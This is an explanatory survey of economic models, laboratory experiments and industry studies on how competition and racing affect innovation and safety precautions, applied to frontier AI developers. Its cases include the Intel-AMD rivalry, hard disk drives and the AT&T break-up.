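Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capabilities, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead them to take fewer. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that can see its rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response keeps both firms slow. Frontier AI firms release models every few months and can change their plans in between, so repeated choices seem closer to the real situation. But a firm can't respond to a single hidden advance that decides the race, and Armstrong and colleagues' model would fit that case better.

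The models also give different results for a frontier with only one firm. When N equals 1, Gan's formula reduces to the discount rate, and the firm takes 69 months, as it would under a common rule. A lone firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model might race at a hazard at which two firms would pace. In Gan's model, the firm is working toward a fixed goal whose value doesn't depend on how far its technology advances beyond that point, so it loses only a little interest on that value by reaching it later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every advance raises profits, without limit. A firm that sees AGI as a finishing line would behave more like Gan's, and one that expects each new model to earn more than the last, more like Fudenberg and Koh's.

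Researchers also disagree about whether one firm's restraint spreads to others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when a firm credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model with N firms, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each firm keeps whether it wins or loses. With a smaller prize, they speed up. The threshold is zero for two firms, so the rival always slows, but it rises to 3 for three firms and 8 for four. Restraint is therefore more likely to spread when there are fewer frontier firms, though rivals may not slow by much. When one of Gan's three firms cuts its research share almost to zero, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% under a common rule.

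The results of all these models depend on the firms believing that the danger is large. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe. If the chance at full speed were 10%, a month's delay by three firms that spent half their compute on research would reduce the hazard by only 0.63%. Even with no prize to win, each firm would accept the delay only if it reduced the hazard by at least 0.75%. The firms would therefore spend more than half their compute on research with or without a contest. A common rule would still slow them down, because it requires a reduction of only 0.25%.

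## Laboratory experiments on racing and innovation

In the models so far, firms are assumed to work out their best strategy and follow it. Experimenters can test whether people behave this way by having volunteers race for money and changing one rule at a time. Because the researcher sets how fierce the competition is, it is easier to tell cause from effect than in a real industry, where competition and innovation affect each other.

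### A direct test of the step-by-step model

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, tested the theory that firms with equal technology innovate to escape competition. Volunteers played firms and paid for research, and each success moved a firm's technology up one step. The researchers varied competition by changing how much two firms earned while their technology was equal. As in the theory, lower earnings meant fiercer competition.

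When competition was fiercer, level players invested significantly more (the escape-competition effect) and players who were behind invested less (the Schumpeterian effect). Fiercer competition also made it less common for players to be level (the composition effect).

The races varied in expected length, and competition discouraged laggards mainly when the race was likely to be short. Suppose, for example, that a leader earns 10 a round, a laggard earns nothing, and two level firms each earn 4 under mild competition or 1 under fierce competition. With one round left, a laggard that catches up gains 4 under mild competition but only 1 under fierce, so fierce competition removes most of the reason to try. With many rounds left, a laggard that catches up might go on to take the lead, which would add 9 a round under fierce competition but only 6 under mild. A Chinese developer that expected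 the contest to end within a year or two would be in a similar position to a laggard in a short race.

The experiment supports the theory's account of how people respond to these incentives. It can't show whether a rival's exit would change how much neck-and-neck AI firms earn, because the researchers set the earnings.

### When both firms are likely to succeed

In the 2005 model, two firms never innovate at the same moment, so when they are level, the one that innovates always gets ahead. *R&D Productivity And The Nexus Between Product Substitutability And Innovation* (Ioannou, Makris and Ornaghi, 2021) allows both firms to succeed in the same round, so a firm's success might only stop it from falling behind.

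Suppose that under mild competition a leader earns 90, a level firm 60 and a laggard 10, and that under fierce competition they earn 100, 30 and 0. Getting ahead is then worth 30 under mild competition and 70 under fierce competition, while avoiding falling behind is worth 50 under mild competition and 30 under fierce competition. If the rival has a 20% chance of success, innovating is worth an average of 34 under mild competition and 62 under fierce competition. If the rival has an 80% chance, it is worth 46 under mild competition and 38 under fierce competition. Fiercer competition therefore encourages research when the rival will probably fail and discourages it when the rival will probably succeed.

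In an experiment by Ioannou and colleagues, players chose their chance of success, from 0 to 80%, separately for when they were level, behind and ahead. Some players had research costs one-fifth as high as others', which should make success more likely for both firms in a pair. The researchers also varied how readily customers would swap one firm's product for the other's. Behaviour largely matched their model, which predicts that easier swapping makes level firms invest more when research is expensive and less when it is cheap, and makes firms that are behind invest less in both cases.

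This qualification is important for AI because each frontier firm can expect its rivals to improve within months. Fiercer competition could therefore reduce closely matched firms' research on routine improvements. The usual escape-competition effect should still hold for research on a new method that any one firm will probably fail to find.

### Effort when players are level, ahead or behind

Other experiments keep competition fixed and measure how effort changes during a race. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* tested the 1987 model by Harris and Vickers. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, as the model predicts. But players generally invested more as they progressed, so being tied may have contributed little to the increase. Contrary to the model, leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and the gap between players mostly didn't affect investment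 as predicted.

Later experiments give more support to the idea that closely matched racers try hardest. *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) studied races that continue indefinitely and offer many prizes. Investment was highest when rivals were close, though in most versions of the game one player eventually gained an entrenched lead. A desire to beat the other player explained little of the players' behavior. A model in which people respond to the money at stake but make mistakes fitted the results better.

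In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people run ten races each. A player needed 16 points of knowledge to win and could buy none, one or two points per round. The second point cost three times as much as the first. If both players invested in a round, each got an extra point from the other's research. A player who did no research couldn't use this spillover.

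The predictions are much the same as in the race model by Fudenberg and colleagues. A gap of two points should be enough to make a follower quit. A race should last 6 rounds if the players start level at zero, and 14 if one player starts two points ahead. The table compares the predicted number of points bought per round with the average in the experiment.

| Player's position | Prediction | Long races (most players start at 0) | Short races (most players start at 8) |
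|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1, if the gap is at least two points | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0, if the gap is at least two points | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The order was as predicted, but followers kept investing even though players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Leaders also worked harder than they would have needed to against a rival who had quit. The averages include one-point gaps, where the theory allows a wider range of choices. If leaders were responding to followers who kept investing, a distant rival may affect a single leader more than the theory predicts. The differences between positions mostly grew in the second half of each session, which suggests that players learned to give up when they were behind, but an AI firm may not get ten races in which to learn this.

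Players also invested more after a round with a spillover, and the increase was largest among followers. The spillover may not have caused the increase, because spillovers happened only when both players were already investing, and a player who invests in one round is likely to invest in the next.

Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose their research jointly or independently. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. If frontier firms behaved like this, an agreement to slow down would be easiest to reach while they were evenly matched and most likely to fail shortly before the most dangerous systems were built.

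### Safe and unsafe moves in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, matched them in pairs and told them that each represented a company in a technology race. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 points more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

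Every Unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out a winner's earnings. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Losers faced no such risk, and one player's setback never hurt the other, unlike in models of an AI catastrophe, where the hazard is shared.

The researchers registered two predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and expected each player's taste for gambling to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 players analysed, Unsafe made up 55.8% of choices at a maximum risk of 60% and 56.4% at 90%.

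The researchers added the 10% group later, and its participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference may not be due to risk alone, because 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of those in the 60% group. The difference was not statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

The payoffs suggest why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose that a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and that the rival always chooses Safe. A player's expected earnings, in points, are then:

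| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One Unsafe move is enough to win the race and is a good bet even at the highest maximum risk. Each player therefore wants to be slightly less safe than the other, much like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

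The other findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. The strongest is that players tended to copy each other. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance to 65%. The researchers had registered a different type of regression, which allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout. In that regression, the coefficient was only 0.282 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

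The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is much thinner. Each step of a lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). The effect was not significant in a version of the regression that left out players' first-round choices. It also applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. Adding up the coefficients gives the estimated effect of a lead in each situation:

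| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe, per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, and after those choices the estimate is reversed, with leaders taking more risks. This may be because players who prefer Unsafe get ahead by choosing it and then keep choosing it. Either way, the paper's title overstates its evidence.

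### Laggards that give up and laggards that gamble

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that laggards take more risks, whereas in many race models a firm that falls far enough behind gives up. Laggards face different incentives in the two kinds of game. In the race that Kassab and Xie studied, every point of knowledge costs money, which a loser never gets back. In the AI race game, an Unsafe move earns extra immediately, and its risk can hurt only a winner. A player with no hope of winning should therefore choose Unsafe every time, whether or not they fear falling behind. For a player who is sure to win a nine-round race, one more Unsafe move adds 1.4 points, but the added risk reduces expected earnings by about 7 points at a maximum risk of 60%, and by about 11 points at 90%.

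A real laggard would also face consequences from an accident. Its customers might leave or its government might punish it, and a large enough catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it was winning. The game probably exaggerates how attractive recklessness is to a firm that is far behind.

A firm that has fallen behind might still have reason to try riskier research methods. In the model in *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016), a firm can use a standard method, which costs a follower more the further it falls behind, or a "crazy" one, which is less likely to work but costs the same at any distance. A follower that is far enough behind switches to the crazy method, so an outsider who looked only at standard research would think it had left the race. For a Chinese developer short of chips, this could mean trying an unproven design that needs less compute. Such a gamble might change who leads,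 but it wouldn't necessarily be unsafe.

People may be reluctant to take risks even when the incentives favour it. In *The Risk of Caution*, master's students in business and technology chose which hypothetical research projects to fund. Most chose lower-risk projects, although the experimenters had set the rewards to favour riskier ones. The students were not trying to catch a rival, so they may have felt less pressure than a laggard would.

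### What volunteers can show about firms

The stakes in these experiments are tiny. The prize in one of Kassab and Xie's races was worth five Canadian dollars before costs, and a player in the AI race who suffered a setback still received £2 for taking part. Such small stakes may be enough to show that people respond to an incentive in the expected direction, but we can learn little from them about how much danger a chief executive would accept for a prize worth billions, or whether a firm would risk its own survival.

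People also tend to invest well above the theoretical level in laboratory contests, which *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) describes as a well-known pattern. The difference between two groups of players is therefore more informative than the amount either group spends. The 2018 finding on competition is more useful than the fact that players in the AI race chose Unsafe 58% of the time, because Fernández Domingos and Han never varied the competition. Every player had one rival and the same prize for beating that rival, so their results can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

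A volunteer in these experiments makes each decision alone, in a minute or two. A frontier AI firm has investors, a board and safety staff who may disagree, and it orders chips years ahead, so it can't copy a rival's last move as quickly. Its managers also know far more about the technology than a volunteer does about an abstract game, but they usually can't see a rival's exact progress, which many of these games show to players.

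The biggest gap in these experiments is the number of players. Two-player races can show how a leader treats a follower, or how level players treat each other, but not how two level leaders respond when a distant third player leaves. *Contests with sequential moves* used three players, but it varied the order in which they moved. To test the effect of a distant player leaving, an experimenter would have to start a third player several steps behind two level ones and remove that player from half the races. Varying whether the leaders could win the third player's customers would then separate the effect of a larger market from the effect of losing a possible challenger.

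## Comparisons across many industries

Economists who study real firms compare industries, or follow one industry over many years, and look for changes in competition that innovation didn't cause. None of the studies below examines a market in which two firms are level in the lead and a distant third drops out. The closest research is on foreign competitors, but it mostly covers their entry, and a rival's exit may not simply reverse the effects of its entry.

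### The British data behind the inverted U

Aghion and colleagues built their 2005 model to explain a pattern in data on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 broad industries, between 1973 and 1994. The sample included companies with names from A to L, plus all the large research spenders. Some industries had too few firms in some years, which left 354 observations, each covering one industry in one year.

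They measured innovation by the average number of American patents that an industry's firms took out, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition as one minus the average profit margin, calculated by subtracting an estimated cost of capital from operating profit and dividing the result by sales. An industry whose firms keep 5% of sales as profit scores 0.95, and one where prices just cover costs scores 1. They preferred margins to market shares because many British firms sold abroad, so a firm's share of the British market could be very misleading.

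The fitted curve allows each industry and each year its own general level of patenting. Apart from those levels, patents are proportional to

exp(387.46c − 204.55c²)

where c is the competition score. This peaks at 387.46 ÷ (2 × 204.55), or about 0.947, which is a margin of roughly 5%. The median industry scored 0.95, so there were plenty of industries on both sides of the peak. According to the formula, an industry with a 10% margin gets 36% fewer patents than it would at the peak, and one with a 1% margin gets 31% fewer. A more typical distance from the peak (one standard deviation of c, or 0.023) costs only about 10%.

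The main difficulty is that margins and innovation affect each other. A company with a very successful invention can charge more for it, so high margins may result from patents, which would make competition look worse for innovation than it is. Aghion and colleagues therefore used three kinds of government action that changed competition in different industries at different times: the Thatcher government's privatizations (such as steel in 1987), the European Union's Single Market programme of 1988, and Monopolies and Mergers Commission investigations that ended in remedies (such as brewing in 1986). They used these policies, along with some figures for the same industries in America and France, to predict changes in competition, and then controlled for the changes left unexplained. The curve hardly changed, and its peak moved only to 0.94. Privatization may also have affected research directly,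 since it gave companies new owners with different aims, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide.

Using margins to measure competition creates another problem in applying the result to AI. Firms normally deduct research spending before they report an operating profit, so a firm that spends more on research shows a lower margin and appears to face more competition, even if its rivals have done nothing. This distortion is much larger for a company that spends billions on experiments than for a brewer.

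Aghion and colleagues also measured how closely matched the firms in each industry were, by averaging how far each firm's productivity fell short of the best firm's. This gap averaged 49%. Industries with a below-median gap patented more at every level of competition, and the curve relating their patenting to competition was steeper, as the model predicts. The difference was statistically significant when they tested the curve's two terms together (p = 0.02), though neither term was significant alone. Gaps were also slightly wider where competition was fiercer, by about two percentage points for each standard deviation of competition.

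If frontier AI resembles the closely matched industries, its firms should respond more strongly than most to a change in competition. But a steeper curve relating innovation to competition also falls faster after its peak, so whether more competition raises or lowers innovation still depends on how much competition there already is.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Correa (2012), in *Innovation and competition*, reanalyzed the same British data and found a break in the early 1980s. More competition went with more innovation from 1973 to 1982, but there was no relation after that. Correa connects the break with the opening in 1982 of an American appeals court that hears patent cases, which could matter for British firms because the data count their American patents. If this is right, the inverted U may have come from combining two periods in which patents meant different things.

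Others doubted the shape of the curve. A quadratic formula can't level off, so if innovation rose with competition and then stayed flat, the formula might still show a fall. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, also noted that the original curve fitted the data poorly on its falling side. Gelman replaced it with two straight lines joined by a bend, which could have kept rising or gone flat. The result was still an inverted U, with a probability of over 99% that the slope is first positive and then negative. But this result holds only because the model gives the curve the same shape in all 17 industries, which include postal services, leather and computer manufacturing.

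The American result changed between two versions of the paper that set out to reconcile British and American data. In a 2011 draft, Hashmi used 7,789 listed manufacturers and found that more competition went with more innovation. In the version published in 2013, Hashmi found a mildly negative relation. Hashmi describes each result as robust to many alternative assumptions. One difference between the versions is how they isolate outside changes in competition. The draft used several measures of foreign competition, while the published version used industry exchange rates (a stronger dollar makes imports cheaper and so puts more pressure on American firms).

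Hashmi also changed the explanation, supposing in the draft that American industries were the more neck-and-neck ones and in the published paper that they were the less so. In the draft's figures, the average technology gap was 0.49 in both countries. So it would be unwise to rely on Hashmi's explanation as evidence that closely matched firms respond well to competition, even though the theory behind it is sound.

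Griffith and Van Reenen list studies from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France that support the inverted U, and studies from Sweden and Japan that cast doubt on it. Spanish data showed a positive relation between competition and innovation. The economists who studied those data explain this by adding the threat of bankruptcy to the model. A laggard that will close unless it catches up has a strong reason to do research, even if catching up would bring it little profit. This offsets the usual discouraging effect of competition on laggards.

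Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the inverted U has "held up reasonably well", and that the relation between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study, so they are well placed to judge but not neutral. Given Correa's and Gelman's results, their second claim looks safer than the first. The rising part of the curve appears in many datasets, while the fall depends more on the period and the method.

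An earlier British study by Griffith, Van Reenen and Richard Blundell separates the effect of competition in an industry from the effect of a firm's size within it. It measured innovation using patents and a list of more than 4,000 important innovations that experts had chosen. Industries that became less concentrated or more open to imports later innovated more. Within an industry, however, firms with a large market share innovated more than others, and an innovation raised their stock market value by more. It could therefore be true both that a large AI laboratory innovates more than its smaller rivals and that the industry as a whole would advance faster with more competitors.

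A 2020 study by Kang of all the cartels that American authorities had prosecuted found more innovation while the cartels operated than after they ended. This is not what the 2005 model predicts, since collusion in that model weakens neck-and-neck firms' reason to get ahead. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, Kang's explanation is that the cartels' profits paid for research that firms couldn't otherwise finance. That explanation would apply less to AI firms as long as investors are willing to fund them far beyond their earnings.

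### Foreign firms that opened sites in Britain

A study of new competitors comes closer to the question of a single rival. In *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (2007, published in a journal in 2009), Aghion, Blundell and colleagues followed 5,161 British establishments in 180 industries from 1987 to 1993. They measured entry by the share of each industry's workers employed at new British sites where foreign firms had just started production. They assumed these entrants used the best technology available, since firms that operate internationally tend to be more productive. They also measured how far each British industry lagged its American counterpart in output per worker.

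The same kinds of policy as in the 2005 study helped them to separate cause from effect. An increase in entry of half a percentage point, which is one standard deviation, had these effects on the existing firms' productivity growth in the following year:

| British industry's position | Change in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Close to the American level | +2.0 |
| Median distance behind | +0.7 |
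| Far behind | −0.6 |

These effects are large compared with average growth of about 1% a year. Productivity can also rise because firms copy the newcomers, but the patents of 174 listed companies followed the same pattern, which suggests that firms near the frontier were also inventing more. Aghion and colleagues explain that firms near the frontier can survive an advanced entrant by innovating, while firms far behind have little hope of doing so and give up.

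American AI firms would be in the top row. But these entrants were at the frontier, so the result is mostly about what happens when a close rival appears. If the effect also works in reverse, the remaining firms would innovate less after losing a close rival.

The result for new British firms is more relevant to a distant rival, because Aghion and colleagues took these firms to be behind the frontier. Their entry had no detectable effect on the productivity growth or patenting of existing firms, at any distance from the frontier. This fits the theory, in which an entrant two or more steps behind the newest technology provokes no response, and an entrant one step behind has little effect on firms close to the frontier. If a Chinese developer is like these entrants, the leaders would behave the same without it.

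However, the comparison is far from perfect. New domestic firms are typically very small, short of money and struggling to survive their first years, while DeepSeek has well-known models and prices many times lower than the leaders'. Firms' lack of response to new domestic entrants may show only that they ignore weak newcomers. An established rival with worse technology could still affect them.

### Chinese imports in Europe and the United States

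The Chinese manufacturers that expanded into Western markets from the 1990s are a better match in this respect. They competed largely on price and took a lot of business. Two groups of economists studied the effect on Western firms' research and found opposite results.

Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) studied firms in 12 European countries from the mid-1990s. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, firms that faced more Chinese imports cut jobs but took out more patents, adopted more information technology and became more productive. Job losses were much heavier at low-technology firms, so activity also shifted towards more innovative ones. To check that imports were the cause, the researchers used the removal of textile and clothing quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The quotas had covered only some products, so the researchers could compare industries that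 suddenly lost protection with those that didn't.

*Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) matched more than 170,000 patents to 6,081 firms listed in the United States. It measured how much Chinese imports grew in each industry between 1991 and 2007, relative to the size of that industry's American market. Imports might have grown because an American industry was already failing, so the paper predicted the growth from China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Japan and Germany.

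Each extra percentage point of Chinese imports reduced firms' patents by about 1.4%, according to an estimate with detailed controls. The average increase over eight years was 4.5 points, which implies a loss of about 6%. For each point, firms' worldwide sales also fell by 0.8% and their research spending by about 1%. The economists repeated the analysis using two changes in trade policy, including the end of the same textile quotas. In each case, one standard deviation more exposure reduced patenting by roughly 10% to 14%, though the estimates from the quotas were imprecise.

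These results depend on how the analysis treats two sectors. Computer makers faced rapidly growing Chinese imports, but their patenting had been booming since before the imports arrived. Chemical firms faced few Chinese imports, and their patenting was stagnant. Unless the analysis adjusts for these differences, imports and patents show no clear relation over the whole period. Autor and colleagues make a good case for the adjustment by showing that patenting in 1975–1991 was already rising faster in the industries that later faced more imports. They also found no fall in patents from universities and governments in the affected fields, so those fields hadn't simply run out of ideas.

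Differences in method don't seem to explain the opposite results. Autor and colleagues applied the European method to American firms and still found a negative effect. Griffith and Van Reenen report that when Van Reenen and others applied the American method to European firms, the effect was still positive.

Both groups suggest that the inverted U could explain the difference. European markets were more regulated and fragmented in the 1990s, so they started with less competition, and Chinese imports moved them up the rising side of the curve. American markets were already competitive, with wider gaps between strong and weak firms, so the same imports pushed them down the falling side. As support, Autor and colleagues found that patenting fell more at American firms that started out less productive, less profitable, more indebted or with less capital per worker, though only the difference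 by capital per worker was statistically significant.

This explanation is plausible, but an inverted U can account for either a positive or a negative relationship after the fact, so the explanation needs independent evidence of where each economy stood on the curve. The margins in Hashmi's draft seem to count against it. American industries had an average competition score of 0.76, compared with 0.95 for British ones, which would make the American industries much less competitive. However, the two sets of accounts may not be comparable, and Britain isn't typical of Europe.

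Other explanations don't depend on the curve. Autor and colleagues mention that Europe's trade with China was more balanced, so the shock may have been milder there. Van Reenen and his co-authors propose that firms couldn't easily let skilled workers go, so they moved them to research when Chinese goods displaced their old products. Similarly, an AI firm that lost customers to a cheap Chinese model could use its idle chips for research. If the Chinese developer disappeared and the customers returned, the firm would need those chips to serve them again.

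The American result works through a different channel, the size of firms. Patents fell roughly in proportion to sales, staff and research spending, so firms generally shrank without becoming much less inventive for their size. The exceptions were firms with low profits or little capital per worker, whose patents fell by more than their sales. If the effect also worked in reverse, AI firms that took over a Chinese developer's customers would do more research because they were bigger. A gain equal to 5% of their market would increase innovation by about 7%, a modest speedup.

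### From the average industry to frontier AI

An industry average can hide what its leaders do. In a hypothetical industry, three leaders each take out 20 patents a year and seven laggards each take out 5, for a total of 95. If competition increases and the leaders raise their output by 20% while the laggards cut theirs by 40%, the total falls by about 2%, to 93. Someone who used that figure to predict how the leaders would respond would expect them to patent slightly less, when in fact they patent 20% more.

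The 2005 study averages over industries as broad as "machinery and computers", with about 18 sampled firms in each. In similar data today, three or four frontier AI firms would probably be a small part of a category full of ordinary software companies. A Chinese developer's exit might also leave the leaders' margins unchanged, in which case a study that measures competition by margins would show no change in competition.

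Frontier AI is probably also outside the range of the British data, where scores ran from 0.87 to 0.99. An AI firm that spent more than it earned would score above 1, the score for perfect competition, while one that earned back its research costs several times over could score far below 0.87. The curve gives implausible predictions that far outside the range. At 0.76, the American average in Hashmi's draft, it predicts less than a thousandth of the patents it predicts at its peak, but American industries actually averaged 5.5 citation-weighted patents, not much below the British average of 6.7.

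Even an accurate average would be a weak guide when there are so few firms. In the study of foreign entry, the effect on industries near the frontier was 2 percentage points of growth, but the standard deviation of growth across establishments and years was 13.8 points. The effect is visible only because such differences largely cancel out across thousands of establishments. With only four AI firms, one company's failed training run or cash shortage could easily outweigh any response to a rival's exit.

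## Studies of industries with a few leading firms

Economists can study one industry closely instead of averaging over thousands of firms. The personal computer processor and hard disk drive industries are fairly similar in structure to frontier AI. Intel and AMD made almost all the processors, and a dozen drive makers consolidated into three. The break-up of America's telephone monopoly and the prosecution of price-fixing cartels are also useful to study, because in both cases government action changed competition abruptly.

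### Intel without AMD

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) studies the processor industry from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD sold 95% of PC processors. AMD spent about one-fourth as much on research as Intel and had the better products in only 17% of the quarters studied.

Goettler and Gordon built a model of the processor industry to study Intel without AMD, which nobody has observed. In the model, each firm sells one processor and chooses its price and research budget every quarter. If its research succeeds, its processor gets 20% faster. A firm that is behind gets more from each dollar of research, because it can learn from the leader. Buyers decide whether to replace the processor they own, knowing that better and cheaper ones are coming.

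The data covered prices, market shares, production costs, speeds in benchmark tests, research spending and the processors that households already owned. Goettler and Gordon chose values for seven unknowns, such as how much buyers care about speed, so that the simulated industry resembled the real one on 15 measures. They then solved the model again without AMD, and also with a second Intel in AMD's place.

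| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone | Two identical Intels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the best processor improves in a quarter | 59.9% | 62.4% | 50.1% |
| Industry research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million | $652 million |
| Average price | $194 | $297 | $147 |

Without AMD, innovation would have been 4.2% faster and prices about 50% higher. The faster pace would have added one extra 20% improvement every ten years, too little to make up for the higher prices, so buyers would have been worse off by about $12 billion a year.

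Research spending doubles in the model when AMD disappears, yet the pace hardly changes, because each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.

The estimated 4.2% effect of removing AMD is too small to rely on. In the fitted model, Intel makes 0.597 improvements a quarter, while the real Intel made 0.557, an error larger than the effect itself. The error may affect the simulations with and without AMD equally and cancel out, but even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The difference in the pace of innovation between one Intel and two identical ones is five times as large as the effect of removing AMD. It is also more relevant to closely matched AI firms, because an equally strong rival forces prices down much further than AMD did.

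### Competing with old processors

In this model, Intel keeps innovating as a monopolist because processors are durable. Of the PCs sold in 2004, 82% replaced an older one. Owners have no reason to buy a new processor unless it is better than their old one, so a monopolist that stopped improving its product would soon lose most of its sales.

Suppose someone who already owns a processor would pay up to $200 for Intel's improved one, which costs $50 to make. Without a competitor, Intel can charge $200 and keep $150. If AMD offers the same person a processor worth $150 to them for $50, which leaves the buyer $100 better off, Intel can charge only $100 and keep $50. In either case Intel sells this person nothing unless it innovates, so innovation is worth three times as much to Intel without AMD.

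The result reverses if firms ignore durability and set prices as if today's sales had no effect on tomorrow's demand. When Goettler and Gordon simulated this, the best processor improved in 44.7% of quarters with AMD and 43.8% without. The main simulations add first-time buyers equal to 2.6% of the market each quarter. If this inflow is large enough, two firms also innovate faster than one, because a monopolist that can sell to newcomers depends less on upgrades.

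In another experiment, AMD stayed in business but couldn't sell to part of the market. (Competitors had accused Intel of rewarding PC makers that used only its processors, and Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle such claims.) Innovation was fastest when AMD was shut out of half the market, 4.8% faster than when AMD could sell everywhere. Partial exclusion resembles export controls more closely than AMD's complete removal does, because a Chinese developer that is short of chips loses only some of its customers. But Intel could raise its prices when AMD was shut out because it had no other serious competitor, whereas American frontier firms would still compete with each other.

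### Hard disk drives

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, asks why established disk-drive makers were slower to innovate than newcomers between 1981 and 1998. The established firms had lower innovation costs and a strong incentive to move first to keep newcomers out, but a new product would take sales from their existing ones. Igami estimates that this form of the replacement effect explains at least 57% of the gap between established firms and newcomers. An earlier draft (Igami 2013) put the figure at 51% or more, so the estimate depends on the version of the model.

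Igami's result is compatible with the one for Intel. Igami compared established firms with newcomers in the same industry, while Goettler and Gordon compared Intel's industry with and without a rival, using a model that has no newcomers. A monopolist could innovate faster than it would under price pressure and still be slower than a newcomer with no existing sales to lose.

The industry later consolidated from a dozen firms to three in about 20 years. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, modelled how firms decide to merge, innovate, enter and leave. They found a plateau-shaped relation between competition and innovation, in which an extra competitor raises innovation when there are very few firms but makes little difference when there are more. The relation varied over time and with firms' productivity.

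If frontier AI follows the same pattern, losing one of five leading firms might hardly affect innovation, while losing one of two would slow it. The pattern was similar in the single-prize races, where the delay was by far the longest when two firms became one.

The end of the plateau is harder to locate. According to Igami, simulations support the usual rule of thumb that authorities should block mergers once three or fewer firms remain. But in the 2016 draft by Igami and Uetake, the best policy was to block them at five or fewer. These thresholds reflect prices as well as innovation, so they don't mark exactly where innovation starts to fall.

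### The break-up of AT&T

In the 1970s, AT&T's Bell System provided more than 85% of local telephone service in the United States and made 82% of telephone equipment. The government alleged in its antitrust case that Bell's local companies refused to connect equipment from other manufacturers. The settlement separated the local companies from the rest of Bell in 1984. They soon began to buy from other manufacturers, and the share of Bell's equipment purchases that went to its own manufacturer fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

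*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it hadn't. The two groups followed the same trend until the government announced the break-up in 1982. Over the next eight years, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's technologies than expected from the comparison, with a margin of error from 7% to 31%. Research spending in the industry also jumped, so the increase didn't come only from companies patenting more of what they invented.

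After the break-up, Bell's successors filed 24% fewer patents than a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, whose patenting had previously tracked Bell's. However, the number of heavily cited Bell patents rose. Other companies' patenting increased by more than Bell's fell. About half of the overall increase came from firms that had already patented in the same narrow field, and over a third from firms with no earlier patents.

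An earlier settlement shows that those firms had lacked access to Bell's customers. In 1956, the government made Bell license its 7,820 existing patents for free but didn't break up the company. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that inventions building on those patents increased by 17%, but only outside telecommunications. Telecommunications equipment makers could now use Bell's technology but still couldn't sell to its customers, so they had little reason to improve the technology.

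### Price-fixing cartels

*Price-Fixing Cartels and Firm Innovation* (Kang, 2025), the published version of the cartel study mentioned earlier, covers all 461 cartels outside finance that American authorities uncovered between 1975 and 2016. It compares their members with firms in neighbouring markets. After joining a cartel, firms filed 28% more patents, patented in more fields, and spent 16% more on research. Once a cartel ended, its members' patenting fell back over several years.

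Cartel members aren't a random sample of firms. They tend to be large, and they may choose to collude when they expect their market to do well, which could raise research spending even without collusion. The later decline makes it less likely that these factors explain the entire result, though the decline in the simple count of patents was not statistically significant in the first four years.

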